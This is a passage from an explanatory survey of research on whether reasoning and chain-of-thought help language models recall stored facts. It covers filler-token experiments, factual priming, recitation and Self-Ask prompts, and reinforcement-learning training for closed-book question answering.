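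In six of the reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning increased both the number of questions answered correctly at least once and the consistency of the answers, so wider guessing cannot be the whole explanation. The three larger Gemma3 models, which reasoned only because a prompt told them to, also answered more questions correctly at least once but became less consistent. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. Calderon and colleagues suspect that reliable recall depends on training a model to reason, but they point out that the model families also differ in size, data and other training.

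### Simple and complex questions

Reasoning might help most with questions that combine several facts, because the model can find them one at a time. Gekhman and colleagues compared the gains for complex and simple questions in SimpleQA-Verified, counting a question as complex if the dataset labels it as needing reasoning or several steps.

For this they reduced each pair of curves to one number, Ω. Let r(k) be the gain at *k* relative to the score with reasoning off:

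r(k) = (pass@k on − pass@k off) / pass@k off

Ω is the average of r(*k*) for *k* from 1 to 100, with each value weighted by *k*. The gain at *k* = 100 counts a hundred times as much as the gain at *k* = 1. This weighting suits a study of which answers a model can reach, but it makes Ω a poor measure of the model's usual answer.

Complex questions did not show a larger gain from reasoning than simple ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. But about nine in ten of the questions involve only one fact, so the complex group was small and its intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The researchers acknowledge that a better test would give a model simple and complex versions of the same question. Still, most of the questions did not need to be broken down, and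 reasoning helped with them too.

Ω was also higher for weaker models, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that these models hold more knowledge they can't reach directly. But Ω is a relative measure, so it favors low starting scores. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% gain, while a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. On WikiProfile, reasoning recovered 19 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 13 for the stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro. Flash gained more because it had missed more of the facts it encoded, and reasoning recovered 42% of the missed facts for both models.

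### Telling a reasoning model to reason

Ma and Hewitt tested separately whether turning reasoning on improves a model's answers and whether adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt helps a model that already reasons. To turn reasoning off, they made the model leave the space for its reasoning empty. They used two closed-book factual tests, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (real Google searches), and for comparison MATH, a set of competition problems. On the factual tests, another model extracted a single answer from each reply, and the reply counted as correct if the extracted answer contained a reference answer.

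Each cell gives the percentage correct with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with reasoning on plus the added words.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 / 60.1 / 61.2 | 24.6 / 30.7 / 32.0 | 25.9 / 80.9 / 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 / 55.1 / 56.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 / 28.7 | 71.6 / 85.8 / 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 / 12.7 / 12.8 | 6.8 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 65.5 / 64.9 / 64.3 |
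| GPT-5.2 | – / 90.8 / 91.5 | – / 57.0 / 58.1 | – / 90.4 / 91.6 |

Turning reasoning off lowered scores on the factual tests by an average of 6.9 points across the three open models. There are no results for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. The two larger open models lost about 14 or 15 points on TriviaQA and 5 or 6 on Natural Questions, while the smallest lost less than one point on either test.

Adding "think step-by-step" raised the scores by an average of 0.8 points. All eight differences were positive, but only four were statistically significant, three of them on TriviaQA. On MATH, the three open models did slightly worse with the added words, though only Olmo's drop was significant. Ma and Hewitt conclude that reinforcement learning has already taught these models to reason well about mathematics, but that they could still get better at reasoning about stored facts. GPT-5.2 is an exception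 to this pattern, since it gained 1.2 points on MATH, more than on either factual test.

Most of the benefit therefore came from having reasoning on, and adding a chain-of-thought phrase to a reasoning model's prompt is likely to help very little.

### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer adds less than turning reasoning on. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models on three closed-book tests. In most models, accuracy did not rise consistently with longer reasoning. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 tokens to 1,024, but nothing more at 2,048. The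 256-token limit had often cut their reasoning short.

Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still be worthwhile, so their results are compatible with the gains on WikiProfile. They also counted wrong answers separately from refusals. With more reasoning, the share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-OSS-20B got wrong rose by 25 percentage points. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. Counting only correct answers would not show this increase, which matters to anyone who relies on a model to decline when it can't confirm a claim.

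### Why an earlier survey found so little

These gains seem to conflict with a well-known earlier paper, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic. Across 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, the average gain was 14.2 points for symbol manipulation, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. For everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

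In a test of 14 models on 20 sets of questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised the average score from 22.6% to 50.2% in mathematics, but only from 73.3% to 77.5% on tests of knowledge. Much of the gain on knowledge tests came from help with calculation. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

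The newer studies leave the ranking in place. In Ma and Hewitt's table, reasoning raises GPT-OSS-20B's score by 55 points on MATH, compared with 15 and 6 points on the factual tests. But the newer studies also show that reasoning can help considerably with factual questions. The difference from earlier studies could come from the questions, the models or the scoring.

The type of question is probably an important reason the results differ. All four knowledge tests that Sprague and colleagues ran are multiple-choice, so they test recognition rather than recall. CommonsenseQA, on which Kojima and colleagues saw a drop in 2022, is also multiple-choice. The survey's category for encyclopedic knowledge consists mostly of tasks that supply documents. WikiProfile's recall questions offer neither options nor documents, and on these even GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, recalled about 10%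 more of the facts with chain-of-thought prompting. Sprague and colleagues concluded that the format made little difference, because two tests without multiple choice also showed little or no gain. But one of those tests requires combining several facts and the other requires long free-form responses, so neither isolates the recall of a single fact.

How much reasoning recovers also depends on the model. Sprague and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and suggested that training models more heavily on chain of thought might bring wider benefits. On WikiProfile's questions, which were the same for models with and without such training, the reasoning models recovered a larger share of the facts they had missed. But R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, also a reasoning model, hardly gained on factual questions. Training a model to reason may do little for recall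 if the model is too small to have stored many facts.

Differences in scoring explain less of the disagreement between studies. Sprague and colleagues had each model always pick the most probable token, which gives one answer per question, while the largest gains in *Thinking to Recall* appear over many attempts. WikiProfile's strict rule, which requires a model to pass all four questions about a fact, also magnifies the effect of reasoning. Under that rule, GPT-5's recall of encoded facts rose by about 23 points, compared with 12 on the direct questions alone. But Ma and Hewitt still found gains of up to 15 points in ordinary accuracy, and Gemini-2.5-Flash gained roughly 7 and 11 points when it answered each question once. For a factual question asked once, a gain of about 5 to 15 points is therefore more realistic than the near doubling that Qwen3-32B achieved over many attempts.

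## How reasoning text brings up a fact

A chain of thought adds no outside information, yet it raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on factual questions by about 7 to 11 points. Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations by replacing the model's reasoning with other text and having the model answer again. Writing the text gives the network extra computation before it answers, whatever the text says (a "computational buffer"). The text may also state related facts that make the right answer more probable ("factual priming").

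### Why meaningless text could help

A language model computes activations at each token's position, layer by layer, and later positions can use them through a mechanism called attention. If 500 tokens come between the question and the answer, the network has 500 more positions at which to compute something the answer can use than if it answered immediately, even if the tokens themselves are meaningless.

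A row of dots allows the model to do more calculations side by side, but not a longer series of them, because information passes only upward through the layers. A result that the network reaches in layer 30 is available only to higher layers at later positions. When the model writes a result down, like the number 3 in the cafeteria problem, the result becomes part of the text and enters again at the bottom layer, where a new calculation can start from it. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), a model with meaningless "filler" tokens can still solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems, while a long enough chain of thought lets it solve problems outside that class.

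Gekhman and colleagues describe the buffer as a way past the depth limit of a single forward pass. That description fits real reasoning but, by the argument above, not meaningless text. If meaningless text helps a model recall a fact, it must do so through parallel computation. That may be enough, since a question about a single fact does not obviously need a long series of steps.

### Repeating "Let me think."

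Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and then had the model answer the question. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct.

| Test | Reasoning off | "Let me think." repeated | Real reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 55.4 | 56.9 |

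The meaningless text produced most of the gain. The comparison with real reasoning is approximate because the last column leaves out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions, which were probably harder than average. If the model had answered all 39 incorrectly, its accuracy on EntityQuestions with real reasoning would have been 54.7%, slightly lower than with the meaningless text.

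When the model had many attempts, no tested length of dummy text fully matched real reasoning on pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more for answers the model rarely produces than for its usual answer.

The gain from dummy text might come from turning reasoning on rather than from the extra computation. A hybrid model may answer better in that mode, for instance because more of its training took place there. To test this, the researchers ran the model with reasoning on but with "Let me think." written only once. This version has the same mode and information as the long one and differs only in length. The long version consistently did better.

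In one example, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong year in answer to a question about Mary Engle Pennington when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it gave the right year, 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the repeated sentence, but answered wrongly with the single sentence. The trace does not seem to have supplied the year, so extra computation is a plausible explanation. But the researchers picked this example to illustrate the effect, and a model that samples its answers can give the right year by chance, so the averages are better evidence.

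The control is open to doubt because a trace of three words is unlike anything the model normally writes, and that alone might lower its accuracy. When the researchers varied the length of the dummy text, performance over many attempts on SimpleQA-Verified rose until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The rise could be due to the extra computation, or to the model doing best when its trace has a familiar length. Evidence from models not trained to write long traces helps decide between these explanations.

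### What earlier filler tests found

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the first tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with rows of dots, some as long as the longest of 100 sampled traces. No number of dots raised accuracy on any of the eight multiple-choice tests, and accuracy fell slightly on some. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why chain of thought helps.

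This was a weak test of factual recall. Real reasoning raised the model's score by 15 points on algebra problems, but by less than 5 on six of the other tests, and it lowered the score on the remaining one. Dots were unlikely to produce a large gain where reasoning itself did not. Multiple-choice tests also measure recognition more than recall.

Pfau and colleagues showed that a network can learn to use dots, but only with unusual training. They trained a small model (34 million parameters, four layers) to decide whether any three digit pairs in a list add up to zero in both positions, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three pairs do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. With dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without them, it did poorly even after five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots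 only when its training also included examples that wrote out the sum of every pair, a calculation the network can do in parallel. Examples in which each step depended on the one before, as in ordinary reasoning, did not teach it to use them. The researchers thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

Later models do benefit from filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, two of the tests on which Lanham and colleagues had found no gain. That figure is the best result across several models, kinds of filler and lengths, so a typical gain is smaller. The kind of filler matters too. More than 64 padding tokens, which developers normally use to bring text to a fixed length, severely lowered the scores of every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

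### Facts inside the dots

If filler gives a network room to recall a fact, the fact should be detectable in the activations at the filler's positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this by giving two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" To answer, a model has to recall that Mozart died at 35 and then add 93. Neither model had been trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought. Each prompt included five examples containing filler.

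DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. Scrambled numbers or letters raised it by about 10 points less. Filler placed before the question did not help on the tasks tested. The buffer explanation predicts this, because attention reaches only backward and the network cannot work on a question it has not yet processed.

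The researchers read the activations with the logit lens, a method that shows what token the network would produce if it stopped at a given layer. When they pooled the readings across the filler, the recalled number was among the top two numbers for 85% of the questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. To test whether the answer depends on what the network computes at the filler, they paired questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the network's stored results at the dots from one question into its run on the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question they had copied from rose from about 96th to 11th place in the network's ranking, and the network gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the network holds recalled facts at positions where the text is meaningless, and uses them to produce its answer.

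This supports the buffer explanation and shows that a model can benefit without being trained as a reasoning model. But it does not show that filler helps a model reach a fact it would otherwise miss, because all these tasks combine recall with something else. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled facts and got the sum wrong, its activations usually contained both facts but not the sum. DeepSeek V3's largest gain, from 31% to 61%, came on systems of equations, which require no stored facts. Some of the gain on the Mozart question may therefore come from the addition. Large models also do not all benefit equally. Qwen 3 480B gained only slightly on a task about letters in names and nothing on addition.

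For pure recall, the evidence therefore comes mainly from the experiment that gave Gemini-2.5-Flash dummy text. The study of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 makes that result more believable by showing how meaningless text can affect an answer.

### Related facts as a cue

On questions about single facts, Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning rarely contains a derivation. It usually lists candidate answers, describes a planned search or mentions facts about the subject. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these facts help, and they compare the effect to a 1975 theory of human memory that says thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall. In the model, a fact it has written becomes part of the context for its answer, which makes the answer more probable if training documents often mention that fact and the answer together.

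This is hard to test because a trace often contains the answer itself, which the model could copy. The researchers therefore prepared a list of facts from each trace. Gemini-2.5-Pro first extracted complete statements, such as "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik", and left out plans, bare names and comments about the question. Gemini-2.5-Flash then deleted facts that only repeated the question. Finally, Gemini-2.5-Pro deleted every statement that gave away the answer, once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given, which might be wrong. A statement that mentioned the answer in another context could stay.

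Gemini-2.5-Flash then received the remaining facts either as additional context in the prompt, with reasoning off, or in place of the reasoning trace, with reasoning on. Because any added text might help as a buffer, each version had a control that replaced the facts with a meaningless sentence repeated to about the same length.

In both versions, the facts raised pass@k considerably more than the meaningless text did. The facts helped more with reasoning on than with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts with reasoning on matched the full trace with much less computation. A stricter filter that deleted every fact containing the answer, in any context, reduced the gain with reasoning off, but the facts still did considerably better than the meaningless text.

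Even the stricter filter may leave clues, because the model may have written some of these facts after it had already settled on an answer. If the model named a Nepalese king early in a trace, a later sentence giving the year he came to the throne could still point to him. The experiment shows that the facts in a trace help the model produce the answer, but it is less clear how many of them the model could have written before it had the answer in some form.

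### The tenth king of Nepal

With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the same list without the tenth king, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

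The added length alone was therefore not enough in this case, and the list made the difference. The list could have primed the answer in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, because nine kings in order resemble an encyclopedia passage whose most probable continuation is the tenth name. It could also have helped by ruling out wrong answers, including the seventh king, whom the model had named without the list. But a question about the tenth item in a series is not quite a question about a single fact, because listing and counting are a natural way to work out the answer. Asking where Oasis played their first gig would be a cleaner example, because it doesn't involve such a series.

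### How much each effect contributes

Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to factual priming. Over many attempts, a short list of facts recovers most of the gain, while dummy text of the same length recovers much less. But when the model answers only once, long dummy text also recovers most of the gain. The two effects must therefore overlap. For many questions, either a few relevant facts or enough dummy text is sufficient, so it makes little sense to divide the total gain between them.

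A list of facts can be short, and a user can prompt the model for one. Dummy text is harder to control because its best length varies and too much of it makes results worse. Both experiments used only Gemini-2.5-Flash, so this comparison may differ for other models.

### When the recalled facts are false

A model that recalls facts to prime its answer can recall them wrongly. If a trace about Oasis starts by placing the band in Liverpool, the next facts and the answer may follow from that mistake. Gekhman and colleagues examined how often false facts and wrong answers occur together. For every question, they took 100 traces and had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each extracted fact separately with a web search. They discarded traces that stated no facts and traces containing facts the checker could not confirm or refute.

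On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces whose facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

The labels in this audit are less certain than its size suggests. The researchers checked 20 of them by hand and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in seven. The researchers also instructed the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it. True facts about obscure subjects could therefore count as false, and models are also most likely to answer questions about those subjects incorrectly.

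Question difficulty alone could produce the pattern, since a model that has stored little about a subject will make mistakes both in its reasoning and in its answer. To control for this, the researchers compared traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces containing a false fact and ten without one, and left out those that the model always or never answered correctly. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers among the traces with a false fact against the share among those without, and fitted a line through the points. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

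If these lines start at zero, a model that answers a question correctly in 50% of traces with only correct facts would answer it correctly in about 42% or 43% of traces with a false one. That is a relative drop of about 15%, far less than the drops of 36% and 55% when all questions are pooled. Most of the pooled difference therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the questions.

Even the smaller drop may be partly an artifact. Suppose that false facts have no effect and that the model answers a certain question correctly half the time. Among ten traces with only correct facts, it might by chance be right in seven, or in three. Either way, its expected accuracy in the other traces is still half. This chance variation flattens the fitted line and gives a slope below 1 even without a real effect. More traces per question reduce the distortion, but with a minimum of ten it could be considerable.

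Comparing traces for one question cannot show whether a false fact caused a wrong answer. A model may confuse two people with similar names early on, and that confusion may lead to both the false facts and the wrong answer. Longer traces have more chances to include a false fact, and the model may also write longer traces when it is having trouble. A direct test would change one true fact in a trace to a false one and leave everything before it unchanged.

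In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice tests and an older model. They replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue. Averaged over the position of the mistake, roughly half of the answers changed on algebra problems, a fifth on MMLU and on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and 7% on easy science questions. The effect was small where the model already did well without reasoning. A false intermediate step may do more damage when the model can recall a fact only with the help of its reasoning.

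### Choosing the better traces

If traces with correct facts lead to better answers, discarding the others should raise accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues estimated the gain using the 100 traces they already had for each question. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen trace led to a correct answer, first among all traces, then among those that stated any facts, and then among those whose facts were all correct.

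| Traces to choose from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

These averages count each question equally, so they also control for difficulty, and they avoid the problem with the fitted lines. They show that, within a question, traces with correct facts are more likely to have correct answers. But excluding traces with false facts raised the model's score by only 1.1 and 1.4 points compared with using all traces that stated facts.

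The researchers used web search to check the facts for the bottom row, so it is not a closed-book result. Someone who can search for every fact in a trace can usually search for the answer as well. The simulation also left out questions for which no trace qualified. In practice, a user would have to generate several traces for each question and would sometimes find none that qualified.

The rule in the middle row requires no search, because a model can detect whether a trace states any facts without checking whether they are true. This simpler rule gave about two-thirds of the total improvement on SimpleQA-Verified and half on EntityQuestions. The researchers think their result is most useful in training, where developers could reward a model for traces that state correct facts. Search would then be needed only during training, and the finished model could answer from memory.

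### Wider guessing, inference or recall

Neither experiment proves that the model retrieves a stored fact. Calderon and colleagues compare recall with two other explanations, which make different predictions.

Most of the reasoning models became more consistent with reasoning on, and the idea that reasoning only makes answers more varied does not explain this. The experiment with "Let me think." also counts against that idea. Real traces differ between attempts and can lead the model to different answers, but repeating this sentence raised the accuracy of single answers even though the text varied only in length.

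Inference is harder to rule out. The main evidence against it is that, on WikiProfile, reasoning recovered a much smaller share of non-encoded facts than of encoded ones. But Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Some of the difference would therefore be expected even if the model were inferring the answers. They prefer recall because it is the simpler explanation for questions that require no chain of deductions.

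That preference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not conclusive. A question may allow deductions even if it doesn't require them, as the king of Nepal example shows. Inference is also possible when the text is meaningless, since the experiments with DeepSeek V3 show that a network can combine facts without writing anything informative. The traces rarely contain derivations, which is evidence for recall, but a model may not write down everything it computes.

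Combining the two studies could give a clearer answer. Researchers could use WikiProfile to identify which facts a model has encoded, then supply equally relevant related facts for encoded and non-encoded targets. If the related facts serve as premises, they should help with both kinds of target, because the model would no longer have to recall them itself. If they help almost only with encoded targets, they are helping the model recall facts it had already stored.

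## Prompts and training that improve recall

If a short list of related facts can give most of the benefit of a long reasoning trace, a user can ask a model to write such a list before it answers. Researchers proposed several prompts like this before developers released reasoning models. More recently, researchers have trained models on factual questions and rewarded them for correct answers.

### Writing down knowledge first

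In generated-knowledge prompting, a model writes short statements about a question, and a second step uses them to choose an answer. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3 with five hand-written examples, each pairing a question with a helpful statement, and usually sampled 20 statements about each new question. They placed each statement before the question and had a model score the possible answers. The method picks the answer that gets the highest probability with any single statement or with no statement.

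One test item is the false claim that golfers try to get a higher point total than others. Without a generated statement, the answering model was almost certain the claim was true. When given the generated statement "The player with the lowest score wins", it was almost certain the claim was false.

The hand-written statements lead toward an answer without stating it. When the question is how many wings a penguin has, the statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird.

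Generating relevant statements before answering raised accuracy on a set of school science questions from 44.9% to 55.0%. GPT-3 wrote the statements and another model, T5, answered the questions, so the gain partly reflects knowledge that T5 may never have stored. But GPT-3 also gained 9 points on a test of numerical common sense when it used its own statements. When T5 took that test, relevant statements added 10.5 points and random sentences added only 1, so the gain depended on the content of the statements.

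Choosing the most confident answer is risky because a false statement can strongly support a wrong answer. Human raters examined statements that changed whether T5 answered correctly and judged 83% of them true. Of the statements that misled the model and the raters considered harmful, 86% were false.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had models write a whole passage from memory instead. They compare this to a student who has to name the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read a sentence that gives it, but can recite 3.14159 26535 and read off the 5. Their method, RECITE, works in the same way:

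1. The prompt shows a few questions, each with a passage that contains the answer.
2. The model writes a passage for the new question.
3. The model answers the question with its own passage in front of it.

In the full version, the model writes 20 passages, answers the question from each one, and gives the most common answer. If a question draws on two articles, the model writes two passages, one after the other, so the second can build on the first.

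Recitation is meant to recreate the conditions of WikiProfile's passage tasks, in which strong models could complete nearly every fact. But the model has to write the passage itself and may get it wrong. More random sampling gives more varied passages but also more errors. As a compromise, Sun and colleagues had the model sample different encyclopedia-style section headings, then write the most probable passage under each. This required extra training, because the models' original training text mostly left out the headings.

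On Natural Questions, recitation raised the score of Codex, an early OpenAI model, from 31.5% to 35.8%, and that of PaLM-62B from 25.8% to 28.7%. The comparison favors recitation, because its answers were chosen by a vote over 20 attempts, while direct answering had only one attempt. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, PaLM-62B scored 26.5% with recitation and 23.7% with chain of thought, which also used a vote over 20 attempts. These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

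### Asking another question first

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Ask, a prompt for questions that combine several facts. Its examples teach the model to write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat this until it can answer the original question. Given the question "Which city had the club where Oasis played their first gig?", a model would first write "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and answer "the Boardwalk". It would then write "Where was the Boardwalk?" and answer "Manchester". Each follow-up question is about one fact, so Self-Ask helps only if the model can recall each fact when asked directly.

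Step-back prompting, from *Take a Step Back* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024), has the model write a broader question, answer it, and then use that answer to answer the original question. If the original question is where Oasis played in a particular month, the broader one could be what concerts the band played in its early years. The broader question may be closer to how an encyclopedia presents the subject, and its answer may include facts that make the one the user wants easier to recall.

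### How the prompts compare on newer models

*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these approaches on two small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons only when a prompt tells it to, and Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four tests. It also gives the average for the three tests that consist mostly of single-fact questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA), calculated from their individual scores.

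| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, four tests | Qwen2.5-7B, single-fact tests | Qwen3-8B, four tests | Qwen3-8B, single-fact tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.6 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Chain of thought | 29.7 | 32.4 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| Self-Ask | 36.4 | 34.7 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Recitation | 38.2 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 38.4 |

In these tests, the model received up to ten facts from a search with each question, so the tests were not closed-book. Each fact was written as a "triple" of subject, relation and object. The researchers deleted every triple that contained the correct answer, so the model still had to supply it. But the remaining triples could cue the answer or serve as premises for working it out. The models also had these triples when answering directly, so the results may differ from what the same prompts would achieve from memory alone.

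The fourth test, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions, each combining two facts, and it strongly affects the four-test averages. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Qwen2.5-7B's Bamboogle score from 12.0% to 21.6% but did not help on single-fact questions. Self-Ask raised the Bamboogle score to 41.6%, as expected of a prompt that splits questions up. Recitation helped most with single facts, adding about 4.6 points.

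For Qwen3-8B, native reasoning beat recitation by two points on average, but most of that difference comes from nine questions in Bamboogle. The two were nearly equal on single facts. On three other tests that combine facts, native reasoning did not help (26.1%, against 26.4% for direct answers), while Self-Ask and recitation both reached about 31%. For single facts, a recitation prompt therefore seems worth trying on a model that does not reason by default, but seems unlikely to help much on one that does. For questions that need several facts, it may help both kinds of model.

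### Rewarding correct answers

Ma and Hewitt tested whether training on factual questions would make a model's reasoning better suited to recall. They trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, without documents or search. The reward for each attempt depends only on the final answer:

- 1 if the answer matches a reference answer exactly
- 0.5 if it contains the reference answer along with other words
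- 0 otherwise
- minus 0.1 if the model does not mark its answer in the required format

The model makes eight attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose all eight are in the right format, and two match the correct answer exactly, two contain it and four are wrong. The average reward is 0.375. Training then makes the exact answers (0.625 above average) more probable, the partial matches (0.125 above) slightly more probable and the wrong answers (0.375 below) less probable. If all eight attempts are wrong in the same format, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about answering that question.

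For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the original model on reasoning traces that had led it to correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the same lenient scoring they used to compare reasoning on and off.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on its own correct traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
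| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The gain was largest on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. On SimpleQA, the lenient score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. The stricter exact-match score rose significantly, from 1.8% to 3.3%, but shorter answers can also raise that score. On TriviaQA, the exact-match score rose by 27 points and the lenient score by 10, so much of what the model learned was to give the answer without extra words.

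The trained model's traces did not look consistently better than the original's, although Ma and Hewitt had expected better reasoning, perhaps with more related facts. They were slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens on TriviaQA instead of 94. When the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it often stated the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then answered with an invented-sounding "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model's entire trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

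The researchers suggest that good reasoning for recall is any text that helps the model recall the fact, even if it makes no sense to a reader. This is possible, since even meaningless text can help. But a trace that contains only the answer is unlikely to have helped the model find it. In such cases, training seems to have improved the model's direct recall more than its reasoning.

### Training without any reasoning

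In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) removed reasoning from the training. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer closed-book questions with a single name or phrase. The reward was 1 if a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answer correct, and 0 otherwise.

Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%, OLMo-2-7B's from 22.8% to 36.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 21.4% to 34.1%. All three models also improved on TriviaQA and PopQA. On all three tests, the trained models did better without reasoning than the original models with chain-of-thought prompting, which helped inconsistently. A vote among 32 direct answers added little to the original models' scores. So training can improve recall without teaching a model to reason, and some of the gain that Ma and Hewitt found may not have come from better reasoning.

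The judge model makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. It never accepted an answer that the annotators rejected, which is good evidence that the models had not learned to exploit it. But it rejected some correct answers, and did so less often after training. Its count of correct answers rose from 45 to 59, while the annotators' count rose only from 56 to 64. The samples are too small to be used to correct the main results, but they suggest that part of the measured improvement came from clearer answers.

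The improvement also depends on how answers are rewarded. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, Llama's score on Natural Questions rose by 2 points instead of 16. They attribute the smaller gain to the many correct answers that received no reward because they were worded differently.

### Rewarding facts that help another model answer

Ying and colleagues wanted to see which facts a trained model recalls, as well as whether its answers improve. Their method, VAKE, trains the model in two stages. In both, the model receives a question with the same kind of incomplete triples they used when comparing prompts.

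In the first stage, called priming, the model writes additional triples instead of an answer. A second model, whose weights do not change, then answers the question from the retrieved and added triples. If its answer is right, the first model receives a reward. For example, a question might ask which city has the club where Oasis first played, when the retrieved triples give only the club's name, the Boardwalk. The first model could add (the Boardwalk, located in, Manchester), which could let the second model answer. Because the second model and the retrieved triples stay the same, any change in the answer must come from the added triples.

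In the second stage, the model writes a chain of thought and answers the question itself, as in ordinary use, without a separate list of triples. The reward depends on the model's own answer. This stage tests whether practice in writing down missing facts carries over to normal reasoning.

After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.9% with reasoning on the four tests in the table of prompts, up from 29.7% before training. That is less than a percentage point above the recitation prompt's average without training. Qwen3-8B rose from 39.3% to 41.4%, compared with 39.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The models were trained on HotpotQA, not on these tests.

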